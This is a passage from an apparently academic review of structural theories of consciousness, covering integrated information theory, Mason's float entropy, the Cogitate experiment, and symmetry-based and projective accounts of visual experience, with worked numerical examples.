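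Next, we test whether the system works as one by replacing the signals in some connections with random noise and measuring how much less probable the predicted next state becomes. Each halving of the probability counts as a loss of 1. Cutting only the connection from B to A lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1. Cutting both connections lowers it to 1/4, a loss of 2. To find where the system is least integrated, we divide each loss by the largest loss that such a cut could cause in any system, which is 1 for the first cut and 2 for the second. Both ratios are 1, and in a tie the larger loss counts, so the system's integrated information, φₛ, is 2. If B copied A but A ignored B, cutting the connection from B to A would cause no loss, and φₛ would be 0. On this theory, systems with one-way wiring therefore can't be conscious as a whole.

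Many overlapping sets of units can have a φₛ above zero, but only the set with the highest value counts as a "complex", the physical basis of an experience. Neither A nor B affects itself, so the pair is the complex here. In an example with three noisy units, Albantakis and colleagues found a φₛ of 0.13 for all three, 0.17 for two of them and 0.04 for one of those two alone. The two units therefore form the complex, and the third is part of its background.

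Once we have a complex, we examine the causes and effects of each of its subsets. A is on because B was on, and A being on will turn B on. This link between a cause and an effect is called a distinction. Its φ is the smaller of the values for its cause and its effect, which here is 1. B has a matching distinction, since it is off because A was off, and B being off will turn A off. The two units together add no further distinction, because we can separate "A acts on B" from "B acts on A" without losing anything.

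A relation is an overlap between causes or effects that involve the same unit in the same state. A's cause and effect overlap because both involve B being on, and B's overlap in the same way. Adding the values for every distinction and relation gives Φ, or "big phi".

| Component | Where it falls | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction of A | B on | 1 |
| Distinction of B | A off | 1 |
| Overlap of A's cause and effect | B on | 1 |
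| Overlap of B's cause and effect | A off | 1 |
| Total (Φ) | | 4 |

The copying pair has no relation between its two distinctions, because one covers B and the other covers A. In the noisy pair, the two units together do have an irreducible cause and effect, which gives a third distinction. This distinction overlaps with that of one of the units, so a relation binds the two. A system of n units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and N distinctions can have up to 2ᴺ − 1 relations. Six units can therefore have at most 63 distinctions and about 9 × 10¹⁸ relations.

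A system's wiring determines how much of this potential it realises. Albantakis and colleagues compared several networks of six units in the same state. In a one-way ring, where each unit copies the one before it, only the single units had distinctions, and Φ was 7.65. A more densely connected lattice of specialised units had 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

They also built three versions of a device that counts eight coins and then opens a gate. All three gave the same outputs and cycled through eight internal states in the same order, but their units were wired differently. One had a Φ of 21.01, another had a Φ of 3.64, and the third split into three small complexes. Systems that behave identically can therefore have different structures of causes and effects, and a criticism known as the unfolding argument starts from this fact.

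### The structure of visual space

Neuroscientists can explain how a brain locates a bright dot and turns the eyes towards it. *Of maps and grids* points out that this doesn't explain why the person also experiences the dot as lying somewhere in an extended field. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) tried to explain that experience. They chose space over colour because people can inspect its structure. Blue just looks blue, but anyone can pick out regions of a dark sky and notice how they overlap.

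They call any such region a spot, whether it is as large as the whole sky or as small as a star. Every spot overlaps itself, and spots bind together in three ways:

- Inclusion: a spot contains smaller spots and lies within larger ones.
- Connection: a spot partly overlaps another, and the shared part is also a spot.
- Fusion: a spot partly overlaps another, and the two together make up a further spot.

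Grasso and colleagues explain that a spot containing no others would feel like a point, and that space would feel fragmented if connected spots didn't fuse.

Haun and Tononi then looked for the same pattern in a simulated row of eight units, A to H. Each unit had a strong connection to itself and weaker ones to its neighbours. They tested all 255 subsets with every unit off and found that 133 had an irreducible cause and effect. The pair CD, for example, had an effect value of 0.081 and a cause value of 0.052, so its φ was the smaller of the two, 0.052. The 133 distinctions had 7,976 relations between pairs and more than 870,000 among triples.

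In 115 of the distinctions, the cause and effect fell on exactly the same units. Grasso and colleagues call this reflexivity, and it is the proposed counterpart of a spot overlapping itself. The other relations have counterparts too. The distinction of CDE includes that of DE. CDE and DEF connect because their overlap, DE, is also a distinction, and they fuse into CDEF. Haun and Tononi derive further features of felt space from these relations.

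| Feature of a spot | Counterpart in the row of units |
|---|---|
| Region | All the distinctions it includes |
| Location | All the distinctions that include it |
| Size | The number of distinctions it includes |
| Boundary | The smallest distinctions connected to it (for ABCD, only DE) |
| Distance from another spot | The region of the smallest distinction that both extend to |

The whole row has no boundary, which matches the observation that the visual field doesn't appear to have an edge with more space beyond it.

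The pattern depends on the wiring. When Haun and Tononi scrambled the connections, the network had more distinctions, 153, but none of them combined inclusion, connection and fusion in the required way. Turning on the four units C to F left the pattern largely in place and strengthened the relations within that region, much as a bright patch stands out in the sky while the space around it remains.

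These results show that a very simple grid can have a causal structure that matches Haun and Tononi's description of space, but not that the grid experiences anything. They did not calculate Φ, so they did not check whether the grid would count as a complex. The pattern of inclusion, connection and fusion is also quite general. Stretches of consecutive days in a year contain one another, overlap and join up in the same way, but nobody thinks that a calendar experiences space. A defender of their account would reply that the units in the grid affect one another, whereas the days on a calendar do not. The explanation therefore depends on the identity claim as well as on the match in structure.

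### Time, objects and colour

Causation matters more in the contrast between space and time. Grasso and colleagues describe the felt present as made up of moments, which also include, connect and fuse with one another. But each moment feels directed away from itself, from now towards what has just passed. They propose that a moment corresponds to a distinction whose cause and effect fall on different sets of units, which occurs in a grid with one-way connections. In their example, the units CDE have a cause over DE and an effect over CD. When the effect of one distinction overlaps the cause of the next, the overlap orders the two, so one moment feels earlier than the other.

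All of this belongs to a single snapshot. A person feels time flowing because of the grid's structure in that one state, not because the state changes.

Grasso and colleagues are extending the approach to objects. To see a mark as the letter S, a person must bind its particular curves to a general concept that also covers S's of other shapes. They expect the underlying structure to be a hierarchy, like the pathway in the visual cortex that runs from simple features to faces and words, but describe this account as unfinished.

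The theory's account of colour is still a research programme. A person can judge that red is more like orange than like blue, but can't break the redness of red into parts by inspecting it. Grasso and colleagues therefore reverse the method and hope to learn about colours by studying neurons. They conjecture that each colour corresponds to a structure called a kernel, which small groups of densely connected neurons would produce. The reason to expect kernels is that the theory has already accounted for space and time. However, critics of structuralism have always been more doubtful about colour than about space, so success with space doesn't guarantee success with colour. A researcher could accept the whole account of space and still deny that redness is structural.

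### What makes the structure intrinsic

This structure is intrinsic because it lies within a single experience. A quality space, by contrast, locates red by its distance from blue, which the person may not be seeing at the time. Grasso and colleagues hold that an experience's own structure explains both how it feels and why it is similar to other experiences. Two visual scenes resemble each other because of how each is put together, just as two molecules react alike because of their atoms and bonds. They welcome similarity ratings as indirect evidence, particularly about colours, but compare a table of these ratings to the periodic table, which lists the elements without explaining how they combine.

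The structure is also intrinsic, meaning it doesn't depend on anything the experience is about. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) treats a stimulus as a trigger that puts the brain into a certain state. The connections within the brain then determine what that state feels like, and it would feel the same if it arose in a dream.

The exclusion rule is in tension with the claim that experience is intrinsic. Whether a set of units has an experience depends partly on whether an overlapping set has a higher φₛ. In principle, a change outside a complex could make some larger system more integrated, and the complex would then lose its experience even though its internal causes and effects stayed the same. So although the complex's structure may be intrinsic, whether it is conscious is not intrinsic in the usual sense of a property that a thing has regardless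 of what else exists.

### Relations from a system's typical states

Jonathan Mason's theory also derives the structure of experience from the brain's own states, but in a different way. *Consciousness and the structuring property of typical data* compares the brain to a library of compact discs. A disc could play Beethoven on one player and noise on another that reads the bits in a different order. But if every disc in a large library must produce well-structured sound, very few reading orders work, so the library nearly determines the right player. Mason proposes that a brain's typical states determine the relations among its neurons in the same way.

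The smallest example has four nodes and three typical states.

| Typical state | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | off | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |

We count how often each pair of nodes agrees. Nodes a and c agree in two of the three states, as do c and d, and d and b. Nodes a and b never agree, and the other two pairs agree once. If we link the pairs that agree more than half the time, we get the chain a–c–d–b. The system wasn't given this arrangement in advance. The chain has a mirror symmetry, like the evenly spaced posts, so these links alone can't distinguish a from b.

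Mason measures how well a state s fits a relation R by its float entropy:

fe(R, s) = log₂ (number of possible states that fit R at least as well as s)

Float entropy is roughly the amount of information someone would need to identify the state if they already knew the relation. Of the 16 possible states, 2 fit the chain as well as state 2 does, so its float entropy is 1 bit. For states 1 and 3, the number is 6, which gives 2.58 bits each. The three typical states average 2.06 bits. The same states average 3.87 bits under a relation derived from a different set of typical states. On this proposal, the right relation is the one that minimises the expected float entropy, which is the average over the states the system tends to be in.

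Mason tested the idea on 105 ordinary photographs by recording the brightness at 25 points in each. Nearby points usually have similar brightness, and the method recovered a close approximation of their 5 × 5 grid, but only for some combinations of point spacing and number of brightness levels. Still, the result suggests how a brain could define the layout of the visual field even though the visual cortex's map of the retina is heavily distorted.

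The theory aims to explain less about colour. A later statement of it, *Quasi-Conscious Multivariate Systems* (2015), seeks to explain why blue looks similar to turquoise and different from red, but concedes that it is difficult to explain how the brain defines blue itself. Kleiner's formal version minimises over two relations together, one among the nodes and one among the values that a node can take. The mathematics is the same whether one takes these relations as the structure of experience or supposes that they hold between aspects of experience that also have a nature of their own.

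Mason's relations depend on how often states occur, whereas Tononi's integrated information theory gives every possible state equal weight and uses what would follow if someone put the system into each one. Two brains with the same wiring but different histories could therefore have different structures on Mason's account but the same structure on Tononi's.

### The direction of causation

This reliance on "what would follow if" adds a direction from cause to effect, which an ordinary physical description may lack. In *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that physical laws relate states at different times without marking one as the cause and the other as the effect. Scientists can often use the same equations to infer a later state from an earlier one or an earlier state from a later one. A causal claim implies that changing one thing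 would change the other, but not necessarily the reverse. For example, heating a room raises the reading on its thermometer, but forcing the reading up does not heat the room.

Their companion paper, *Causal Stance* (2026), concludes that two models may differ causally but be indistinguishable in purely physical terms. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) likewise describes causal relations as an additional structure that physical laws alone do not specify.

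The copying pair, for example, alternates between "A on, B off" and "A off, B on" when left alone. A film of it would follow the same rule when played backwards, so the sequence alone doesn't show that the earlier state produces the later one. We know B copies A because we assumed that switching A would switch B at the next tick. This assumption is also part of Tononi's theory, since its table of probabilities describes what happens after someone sets the units.

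If Ohmura and Kuniyoshi are right, "structure" means something different in this theory than in physics. A complete list of a brain's states and the equations connecting them might not determine its cause-effect structure, and so would not determine its experience. A defender could answer that the equations settle what would follow from any starting state, and that causal direction follows the order of events in time. That would be enough for the table, but it leaves open whether being earlier is the same as being a cause. Restricting structure to causal relations also gives the theory an answer to Newman's objection. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi don't claim that adding causal direction explains consciousness, and they say their model does not directly explain subjective experience.

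### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the theory so far. The test compared it with global neuronal workspace theory, according to which a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions and pass marks in advance with a neutral group, the Cogitate consortium, which then collected and analysed the data.

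The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few target images. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. Everyone could see the images clearly, so the researchers tested which brain activity corresponds to the content and duration of an experience, and did not compare seeing with not seeing.

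Tononi's side predicted that information about the images would be mainly at the back of the brain. In the electrode data, a computer could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using activity there, compared with about 70 per cent using prefrontal activity. It could identify which way a face was turned only by using activity at the back of the brain, and adding prefrontal data never improved its accuracy. The consortium had not treated this prediction as critical for integrated information theory.

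The theory also predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image did. Of 657 electrodes there, 25 behaved this way. The activity carried lasting information about whether the image was a face or an object, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even though the person could still see the face. The workspace theory did worse on this test. It predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed that pattern in the main analysis.

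Integrated information theory failed most clearly in its prediction that early visual areas and areas specialised for faces or objects would stay synchronised in fast rhythms for as long as the image was visible. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchrony in slower rhythms, lasting under 0.75 seconds in the electrode data. An alternative measure detected links in the fast rhythms, but these were also brief. The electrode evidence is limited because only four patients in the alternative analysis had electrodes in the right places. The magnetic recordings didn't show the predicted pattern either.

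*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that neither theory's central prediction "survived intact" and that the consortium declined to give a verdict. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a plan for testing the same theories in monkeys and mice.

The Cogitate researchers tested proposals about where the relevant brain activity is and how long it lasts. They did not calculate Φ or work out a cause-effect structure, which is far beyond current methods for a human brain. They acknowledge that theorists could revise the tested proposals and keep the mathematical core. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the claim that experience is nothing but structure.

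Integrated information theory distinguishes a neuron that is silent from one that can't fire. A silent neuron still contributes to the structure of causes and effects, because it could have been active. In a simulated network of five units, Albantakis and colleagues found that switching one unit off left the number of distinctions at 23, while disabling it reduced the number to 14 and cut Φ from 22.26 to 3.35. Grasso and colleagues predict that altering the structure in people's brains should alter their experience, even when activity and behaviour stay comparable. They accept that it would count against the theory if the experience didn't change. They also predict that damage to part of the visual cortex should warp the space around the blind region as well as leave a gap, which another adversarial collaboration is testing.

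### Grids and power networks

If a grid of neurons feels like space because of its causes and effects, with no further ingredient, then a manufactured grid with the same causes and effects must feel like space too, so long as it forms a complex. It needs no eyes, no memory and nothing to look at. In Haun and Tononi's simulation, all the units were off. (The theory denies experience to a grid that a digital computer merely simulates.)

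Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, extend the list to large electrical power networks, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks. They argue that Φ measures how effectively a varied network transmits information throughout itself, and that Tononi has mistaken this for consciousness. In their view, the conclusion that power networks are conscious should have counted as evidence against the theory, but the theory's supporters accepted that conclusion.

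The theory does shorten the list, because a connected system must also be more integrated than any set of units that overlaps with it. In one simulation by Albantakis and colleagues, a network of six units had a φₛ of 0.15, but four of the units had 0.27 on their own, so the network as a whole did not count. By the same reasoning, a social network would not be conscious if its members' brains were more integrated than the network. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) think tables, planets and stars probably fail this test too. They call the many tiny complexes that remain "ontological dust", and say these would not be conscious in any meaningful way.

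This reply works better for social networks than for grids, because it gives no general reason why a well-made grid should fail. The lattice with a Φ of 11,452 had only six units. Finding the answer for a power network would require comparing every candidate set of parts at every scale, which nobody can do.

Supporters can also argue that intuition is a poor guide here, because people judge consciousness by behaviour, which the theory treats as irrelevant. Tononi and Boly maintain that a theory must be validated in humans, who can report what they experience, before anyone applies it to other systems. This is reasonable, and it means that a strange conclusion about power networks does not refute the theory. But it also means that the conclusion is only as credible as the human evidence, which so far concerns brain regions and the timing of their activity more than the structure itself. The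 case for a conscious grid would be much stronger if researchers altered the connections in a person's visual cortex, left its activity unchanged and found that perceived space warped as predicted.

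## Symmetry as the basis of visual experience

If someone slides a tomato across a table, it still looks like the same tomato, but in a different place. Several researchers think the structure of experience comes from this combination of change and sameness. They start with the transformations a stimulus can undergo, such as a shift or a rotation, and ask which features of the brain's response stay the same and which change with the stimulus. On this symmetry view, felt space gets its structure from the ways things can move, whereas Tononi's theory explains it by the causes and effects within a grid of neurons.

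Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026) give the most detailed version in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*. They apply it to sight and hearing, and rely on a property of neural systems called equivariance.

### Orbits on a ring of eight units

A system is equivariant if transforming its input changes its internal state in a matching way. Let x be a stimulus, g a transformation in some group, and f the function from stimuli to neural states. The system is equivariant if

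f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x)

for every x and every g, where ρ(g) is the change in the neural state that corresponds to g. Shifting an image and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then shifting the neural state. If ρ(g) never changes anything, the system is invariant, and responds in the same way wherever the stimulus is.

A simple example is a ring of eight light detectors, numbered 1 to 8, with a neuron behind each. Every neuron adds up the signals from its own detector and the two beside it. A spot of light on detector 3 activates neurons 2, 3 and 4. Moving the spot to detector 4 activates neurons 3, 4 and 5, so the response also moves one step. The group consists of the shifts by 0 to 7 steps, since a shift by eight steps returns everything to its start.

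The orbit of a state is the set of states that the group can turn it into. When neurons 2, 3 and 4 are active, the orbit has eight states, one for each position of the pattern. When only neurons 2 and 4 are active, the state belongs to a different orbit, because no shift can close the gap between them. Treating each orbit as a single point gives the quotient space. A point in this space specifies which pattern is on the ring but not where it is. A principal bundle is a space that divides into orbits so regularly that each one is a copy of the group.

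### Modality, signature and attribute

Oizumi and colleagues assume, as Lyre does, that the structure of neural states mirrors the structure of experiences. They then match each part of the bundle to a level of experience.

| Part of the bundle | Level of experience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry group | Modality | Hues form a circle, pitches a line or helix |
| Point in the quotient space | Signature: what someone perceives | A cat |
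| Position on an orbit | Attribute: how it appears | The cat's location |

For colour, hue is the attribute, while saturation and lightness make up the signature. For sound, pitch is the attribute and timbre the signature. Raising the pitch of a piano note keeps the sound on the same orbit, while replacing the piano with a pure tone moves it to a different one. Oizumi and colleagues present these as plausible candidates and don't claim that anyone has established equivariance for them.

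The theory's main prediction is that attributes are rigid and signatures are plastic. Since every orbit has the shape of the group, people who share a symmetry must have orbits of the same shape. But learning can rearrange the quotient space, so one person might find the letters M and W similar while another finds V and W similar. To compare two people, researchers would first check whether their orbits have the same shape, then measure how closely their quotient spaces agree.

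"The same shape" is a weak condition here, because a circle counts as having the same shape as any lopsided loop. Two people could both have a circle of hues but space the hues very differently. The ring shows that the group puts few constraints on distance. If one neuron is active, all eight positions of the pattern are equally far apart, because any two of these states differ in two neurons (a distance of √2, or about 1.41). If three neighbouring neurons are active, the distance is 1.41 for a shift of one step, 2 for two steps and 2.45 for three or four. The group is the same in both cases, but only the wider pattern makes neighbouring positions more alike than distant ones. Oizumi and colleagues also have results in which distances carry over, but these need stricter conditions on the neurons.

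### Patterns that have no position

An earlier preprint of *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* called the bundle a "complete and rigorous characterization" of the neural geometry. The published version drops "complete" and says the bundle "uniquely" characterises this geometry, but uniform patterns are a problem for both claims.

If all eight neurons on the ring are active, every shift leaves the state unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. When each neuron is either on or off, the ring has 256 states, which fall into 36 orbits.

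| Size of orbit | Example | Shifts that change nothing | Number of orbits | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All neurons on | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Every second neuron on | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Two opposite neurons on | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 8 | Three neighbours on | 1 | 30 | 240 |

As Oizumi and colleagues state, a principal bundle needs a free action, which means that only the identity transformation leaves any state unchanged. On the ring, 16 of the 256 states do not meet this requirement.

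Equivariance makes the exceptions unavoidable. If a shift leaves the stimulus unchanged, then g·x = x, so

ρ(g)·f(x) = f(g·x) = f(x)

and the shift leaves the neural state unchanged as well. An equivariant system can have a free action on its states only if it never receives a uniform stimulus. Total silence is a further exception in many models, because every linear transformation leaves a state of zero activity as it is.

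People see uniform fields, such as a clear sky that fills their view. The account is partly right about this experience, since the blue as a whole has no location when there is nowhere else in the view it could be. But the blue also looks spread out, with a left side and a right side, and nothing in an orbit with one member corresponds to that. Haun and Tononi's grid accounts for this spread better because its structure of overlapping regions remains when every unit is off.

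Greys cause the same difficulty. Hue is the angle around the central axis of the colour solid, and greys lie on that axis, where a rotation has no effect. Oizumi and colleagues describe a fading colour as moving towards the axis until its signature changes from chromatic to achromatic. But at the axis the circle of hues has shrunk to a point, so the action is no longer free. They allow that a symmetry may hold in only part of a perceptual space. The bundle would then still hold for the other colours but leave out black, white and grey.

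The standard way to handle such cases is to sort states by which transformations leave them unchanged and describe each class separately. This covers every pattern on the ring, including the uniform ones. But some orbits are then not copies of the group, so the argument that attributes have the same shape in everyone needs an extra premise about which class each person's states belong to. I think orbits can give a complete description, which a principal bundle can't.

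### How much depends on the choice of group

The preprint claimed that the group "defines" the nature of a modality, and the published paper says that the group constrains it. The change is an improvement, because groups with different structures can have orbits of the same shape. If a picture can shift and rotate, the order matters, since rotating about a fixed point and then shifting gives a different result from shifting first. If an object can shift and change hue, the order doesn't matter. The two groups are not isomorphic, but in both cases the orbit is a plane of positions combined with a circle, so the shape of the orbit doesn't determine which group produced it.

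Different senses also share symmetries. Oizumi and colleagues note that the brain's map of the skin is equivariant to the location of a touch, much as early visual cortex is to the location of a light. Symmetry under shifts in location therefore can't distinguish sight from touch. Only the complete symmetry groups of the two senses might distinguish them, and nobody has worked out the complete group for any sense.

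The choice of group also determines what counts as a signature and what counts as an attribute. If the group contains only shifts, the tomato's redness belongs to its signature, because it stays the same as the tomato moves. The account then implies that learning could change how its hue relates to others. If the group also contains rotations of hue, the redness is an attribute and the relations between hues are fixed. Oizumi and colleagues can answer that the relevant group is the total group a brain has learned, and they describe how to build it in stages. They also suggest that this group may be so large that it leaves little room for signatures to vary, which could be why people's experiences are so alike. But until someone measures the group, the account is compatible with people's experiences being widely alike or very different.

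Scenes with several objects are harder still. Moving the tomato and the cup together keeps the scene on the same orbit, but moving only the cup puts the scene on a different one, just as activity in neurons 2 and 3 is on a different orbit from activity in neurons 2 and 4. The cup's position relative to the tomato therefore counts as part of what the person sees, not as an attribute of the cup. Each object could be given its own group of shifts, but then the brain must already have separated the objects, and the symmetry doesn't explain how it does that.

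### Broken symmetry

Ryota Kanai, a co-author of the paper, had put the idea differently in a May 2025 talk. According to the abstract in AI-PHI's *Qualia and Symmetry*, each modality corresponds to a symmetry group, and specific qualities such as colours and pitches arise when biology or experience partly breaks the symmetry. If the eight positions on the ring stand for hues and all the neurons are alike, every hue has the same relations to the rest. If neuron 5 instead responds at half strength, the hues near it gain relations that help identify them.

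This version fits the colour-matching study by Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, because the study's success suggested that the structure of colour experience is asymmetric. The 2026 paper defines its symmetries by how the neural encoder responds to transformations, so asymmetric perceived distances don't refute it. That position is consistent, but it means that symmetry accounts for the existence of a circle, while the asymmetries account for where red is on it. The asymmetries are therefore more relevant to why red looks the way it does.

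Kanai also stressed in the talk that qualities must depend on the intrinsic properties of a network, in the spirit of integrated information theory, and drew on earlier work with "meta-networks", networks that analyse other networks. The 2026 paper moves away from integrated information theory and traces the structure of experience to symmetries of the input that the network has learned to preserve.

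Geometric hallucinations are probably the best example of broken symmetry shaping an experience. People who take certain drugs or look at flickering lights often see four types of pattern: tunnels and funnels, spirals, lattices such as honeycombs, and cobwebs. *Geometric visual hallucinations, Euclidean symmetry and the functional architecture of striate cortex* (Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues, 2001) explains them with a model of the primary visual cortex. The model's wiring is unchanged by shifts, rotations and reflections of the cortical sheet, as long as each cell's preferred edge orientation turns too. When the cortex becomes more excitable, uniform activity becomes unstable and gives way to stripes or grids.

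The map from the eye to the cortex is roughly logarithmic, so rings at 2, 4, 8 and 16 degrees from the centre of gaze are about equally spaced on the cortex. Stripes that run one way across the cortex therefore correspond to concentric rings in the visual field. Stripes at right angles to those correspond to rays, and slanted stripes correspond to spirals. The model accounts for all four types once grids and orientation patterns are added.

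The shapes follow from the wiring and the map, which supports the claim that symmetry influences the character of experience. But the model assumes that activity at a place in the cortex looks like something at the corresponding place in the visual field, and it doesn't explain why the activity should look like anything.

### Perspective as a group of transformations

The Projective Consciousness Model applies symmetry to a person's point of view. According to *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2020), the brain unconsciously models its surroundings with ordinary distances, and consciousness presents this model from a viewpoint using projective geometry, the geometry of perspective drawing. *The Moon Illusion explained by the Projective Consciousness Model* (2018) likewise holds that conscious space approximates a three-dimensional projective space.

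A simple projective transformation sends a point at (x, y, z), where z is its distance ahead, to

(x, y, z) / (1 + z)

Two rails run past a viewer, one metre to the left and one metre to the right. At distances of 1, 3 and 9 metres, the transformation puts each rail 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 from the centre, so the rails approach each other and would meet at infinity. Straight lines stay straight, but sizes and angles change. In general, an invertible four-by-four matrix specifies the transformation. Applying two transformations in turn multiplies their matrices, so the transformations form a group.

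*The Projective Consciousness Model* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2023) reviews a test with the Moon illusion, in which the Moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky. People in virtual reality adjusted a moon near the horizon until it looked the same size as one higher up. The higher moon looked smaller when the landscape was visible, but the effect disappeared when the landscape was hidden. The model predicted the curve of the participants' judgements better than a straight line did. However, a straight line is easy to outperform, and the researchers estimated the model's parameters from the participants' own judgements.

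The same group has put the model into robots and virtual humans. Each agent imagines how its internal view would change if it moved, and chooses the move with the best expected outcome. In one simulation, a robot liked a certain cube but disliked a second robot, which it expected to want the cube too. The researchers swapped the positions of two cubes. The first robot kept away from the cube if the second had seen the swap, but approached it if the second had been facing the other way, because it expected the second robot to go to the wrong place.

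A mathematical comparison by Rudrauf and colleagues is more informative about symmetry. They studied agents searching for an object whose location was uncertain, and changed only the group of transformations that structured the agents' internal space. Agents with the projective group approached the object, while agents with the Euclidean group, which contains shifts and rotations, did not. In a projective space, an object gets larger as the agent approaches it, so the agent expects to learn more. Shifts and rotations leave its size unchanged. The result shows that an internal symmetry can affect what an agent does, which is evidence about ability.

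According to *The Projective Wave Theory of Consciousness* (2024), the model makes projective space the basis of phenomenal consciousness. Rudrauf and colleagues are more cautious. They set aside the question of how the geometry of experience arises, and aim to model that geometry and test the model against behaviour. The robots would act the same way whether or not they experienced anything.

Projective space also relates to its group differently than a principal bundle does. The group's transformations can take any point in the space to any other, so the space is a single orbit and its quotient is one point. The things seen from the viewpoints the group supplies therefore have to come from the world model. Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues (2024), in *Dualities in G-Spaces May Underly Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness*, warn that in more general spaces with a group action, a slight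 disturbance of the sensory signal can put the resulting state on a different orbit. On the ring, for example, making one neuron in a uniform pattern slightly more active enlarges the orbit from one state to eight. They suggest that a fibre bundle, which is more general than a principal bundle, might solve the problem.

Rail and Selby (2023), in *Re-evaluating the structure of consciousness through the symintentry hypothesis*, look for a deeper symmetry beneath the Projective Consciousness Model. They start from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's idea that a mathematical group underlies our knowledge of objects. A person comes to know an object by relating views of it from many angles, and the changes of view form a group. Rail and Selby treat these changes as rotations and represent them with quaternions, which are numbers with four components. They argue that consciousness of something needs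 a more powerful version called dual quaternions.

They support their proposal with a thought experiment about how such a system might have evolved, and they report no data that would favour it over a rival. They also mention that computer animation and satellite tracking use quaternions. The mathematics may describe how views of an object fit together, but it evidently works just as well in machines that nobody thinks have experiences.

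### Whether tracking the world requires equivariance

All these proposals assume that brains have the symmetries in question. Ruffini (2025), in *Compositional Symmetry as Compression*, argues that an agent must have them if it tracks the world accurately. The argument starts from the premise that natural input consists of transformed versions of a reference image I₀. If the image shows a cat, the transformations γ include changes in its pose, its fur and the lighting. The agent's internal state x changes at a rate F(x; w, I), where w stands for its connection weights and I for the current image, and a readout p(x) has to stay close to the image. When the image undergoes a transformation, the readout has to follow. Ruffini concludes that the agent's dynamics must respect the transformation too:

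F(γ·x; w, γ·I) = γ·F(x; w, I) and p(γ·x) = γ·p(x)

This restricts the weights. On the ring, for example, every neuron would have to combine the signals from its neighbours in the same way.

The conclusion does not follow from tracking alone. A system could store eight unrelated codes for the eight positions of a spot, along with a table for reading them. It would track the spot perfectly even if its weights followed no pattern. We could still call this system equivariant by defining a "shift" of its state as whatever takes each code to the next. But then any system that responds differently to different stimuli is equivariant, because we can always define ρ(g)·f(x) to be f(g·x). Equivariance is a substantial constraint only when ρ(g) has to be simple, or when the same ρ(g) has to work for patterns that were not used to find it. This applies to both the principal bundle account and Ruffini's.

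The premise is also open to question, because every transformation in a group has an inverse, but some actions, such as eating a tomato, can't be undone. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) works out the conditions a world must meet for symmetry groups to fully describe an agent's actions. Ruffini uses pseudogroups, whose transformations need only apply locally. This helps when a shift would push an object out of view, but not with irreversible actions, because local transformations still have inverses. Ruffini accepts that the approach may fail when the process behind the input is very complex, and leaves experimental tests to future work.

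### Symmetry in the brain

Everyday perception gives the symmetry view some support. A plate looks round from many angles, and a person walking away doesn't seem to shrink. Pizlo and de Barros (2021), in *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception*, treat such constancies as symmetries, because something perceived stays the same through a transformation. But constancy has limits, and faces, for example, are much harder to recognise upside down. Constancy is also a form of invariance, and Oizumi and colleagues note that invariance alone does not produce a principal bundle. Their account needs neural states that also keep track of the transformation.

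The primary visual cortex does this for position, since moving a light across the retina moves the activity across the cortex in an orderly way. The map is roughly logarithmic, so a shift from 1 to 2 degrees moves the activity about as far as a shift from 8 to 16 degrees, and a rigid shift of the image doesn't produce a rigid shift of the activity. The visual field also has edges, unlike the ring, and an image that moves beyond an edge is lost. *Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (2026) develops a version of equivariance for bounded regions that treats the interior, edges and corners separately. In a network with several layers, the region where exact equivariance holds can shrink from one layer to the next.

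Further along the visual pathway, in the inferior temporal cortex, neurons respond similarly when an object's position or size changes, but populations of these neurons still carry information about position and size, as the bundle account requires. In area V4 of the monkey brain, researchers have found neurons arranged in a circle according to the hues they respond to most strongly. This fits a circular orbit but doesn't test equivariance. A test would require rotating the hues of many images and checking whether a single rule predicts how the neurons' responses change.

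Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this more closely with rotated images in *Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations*. They recorded large populations of neurons in four visual areas of mouse cortex. The responses fitted a model in which rotating an image rotates the population's activity, a property called equivariance, and they became more invariant in higher areas. Common artificial vision networks also became more invariant from layer to layer but were not equivariant to rotation. So a system can learn to recognise objects without acquiring this symmetry, which counts against treating it as inevitable.

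No brain is exactly equivariant, so Oizumi and colleagues treat exact equivariance as an ideal against which to measure departures. Suppose neuron 5 on the ring responds at half strength. Moving the spot from detector 3 to detector 4 should produce full activity in neurons 3, 4 and 5, but neuron 5 reaches only half. The error has length 0.5 and the expected response has length √3, so the departure is about 29 per cent. Oizumi and colleagues don't say how large a departure would refute the account.

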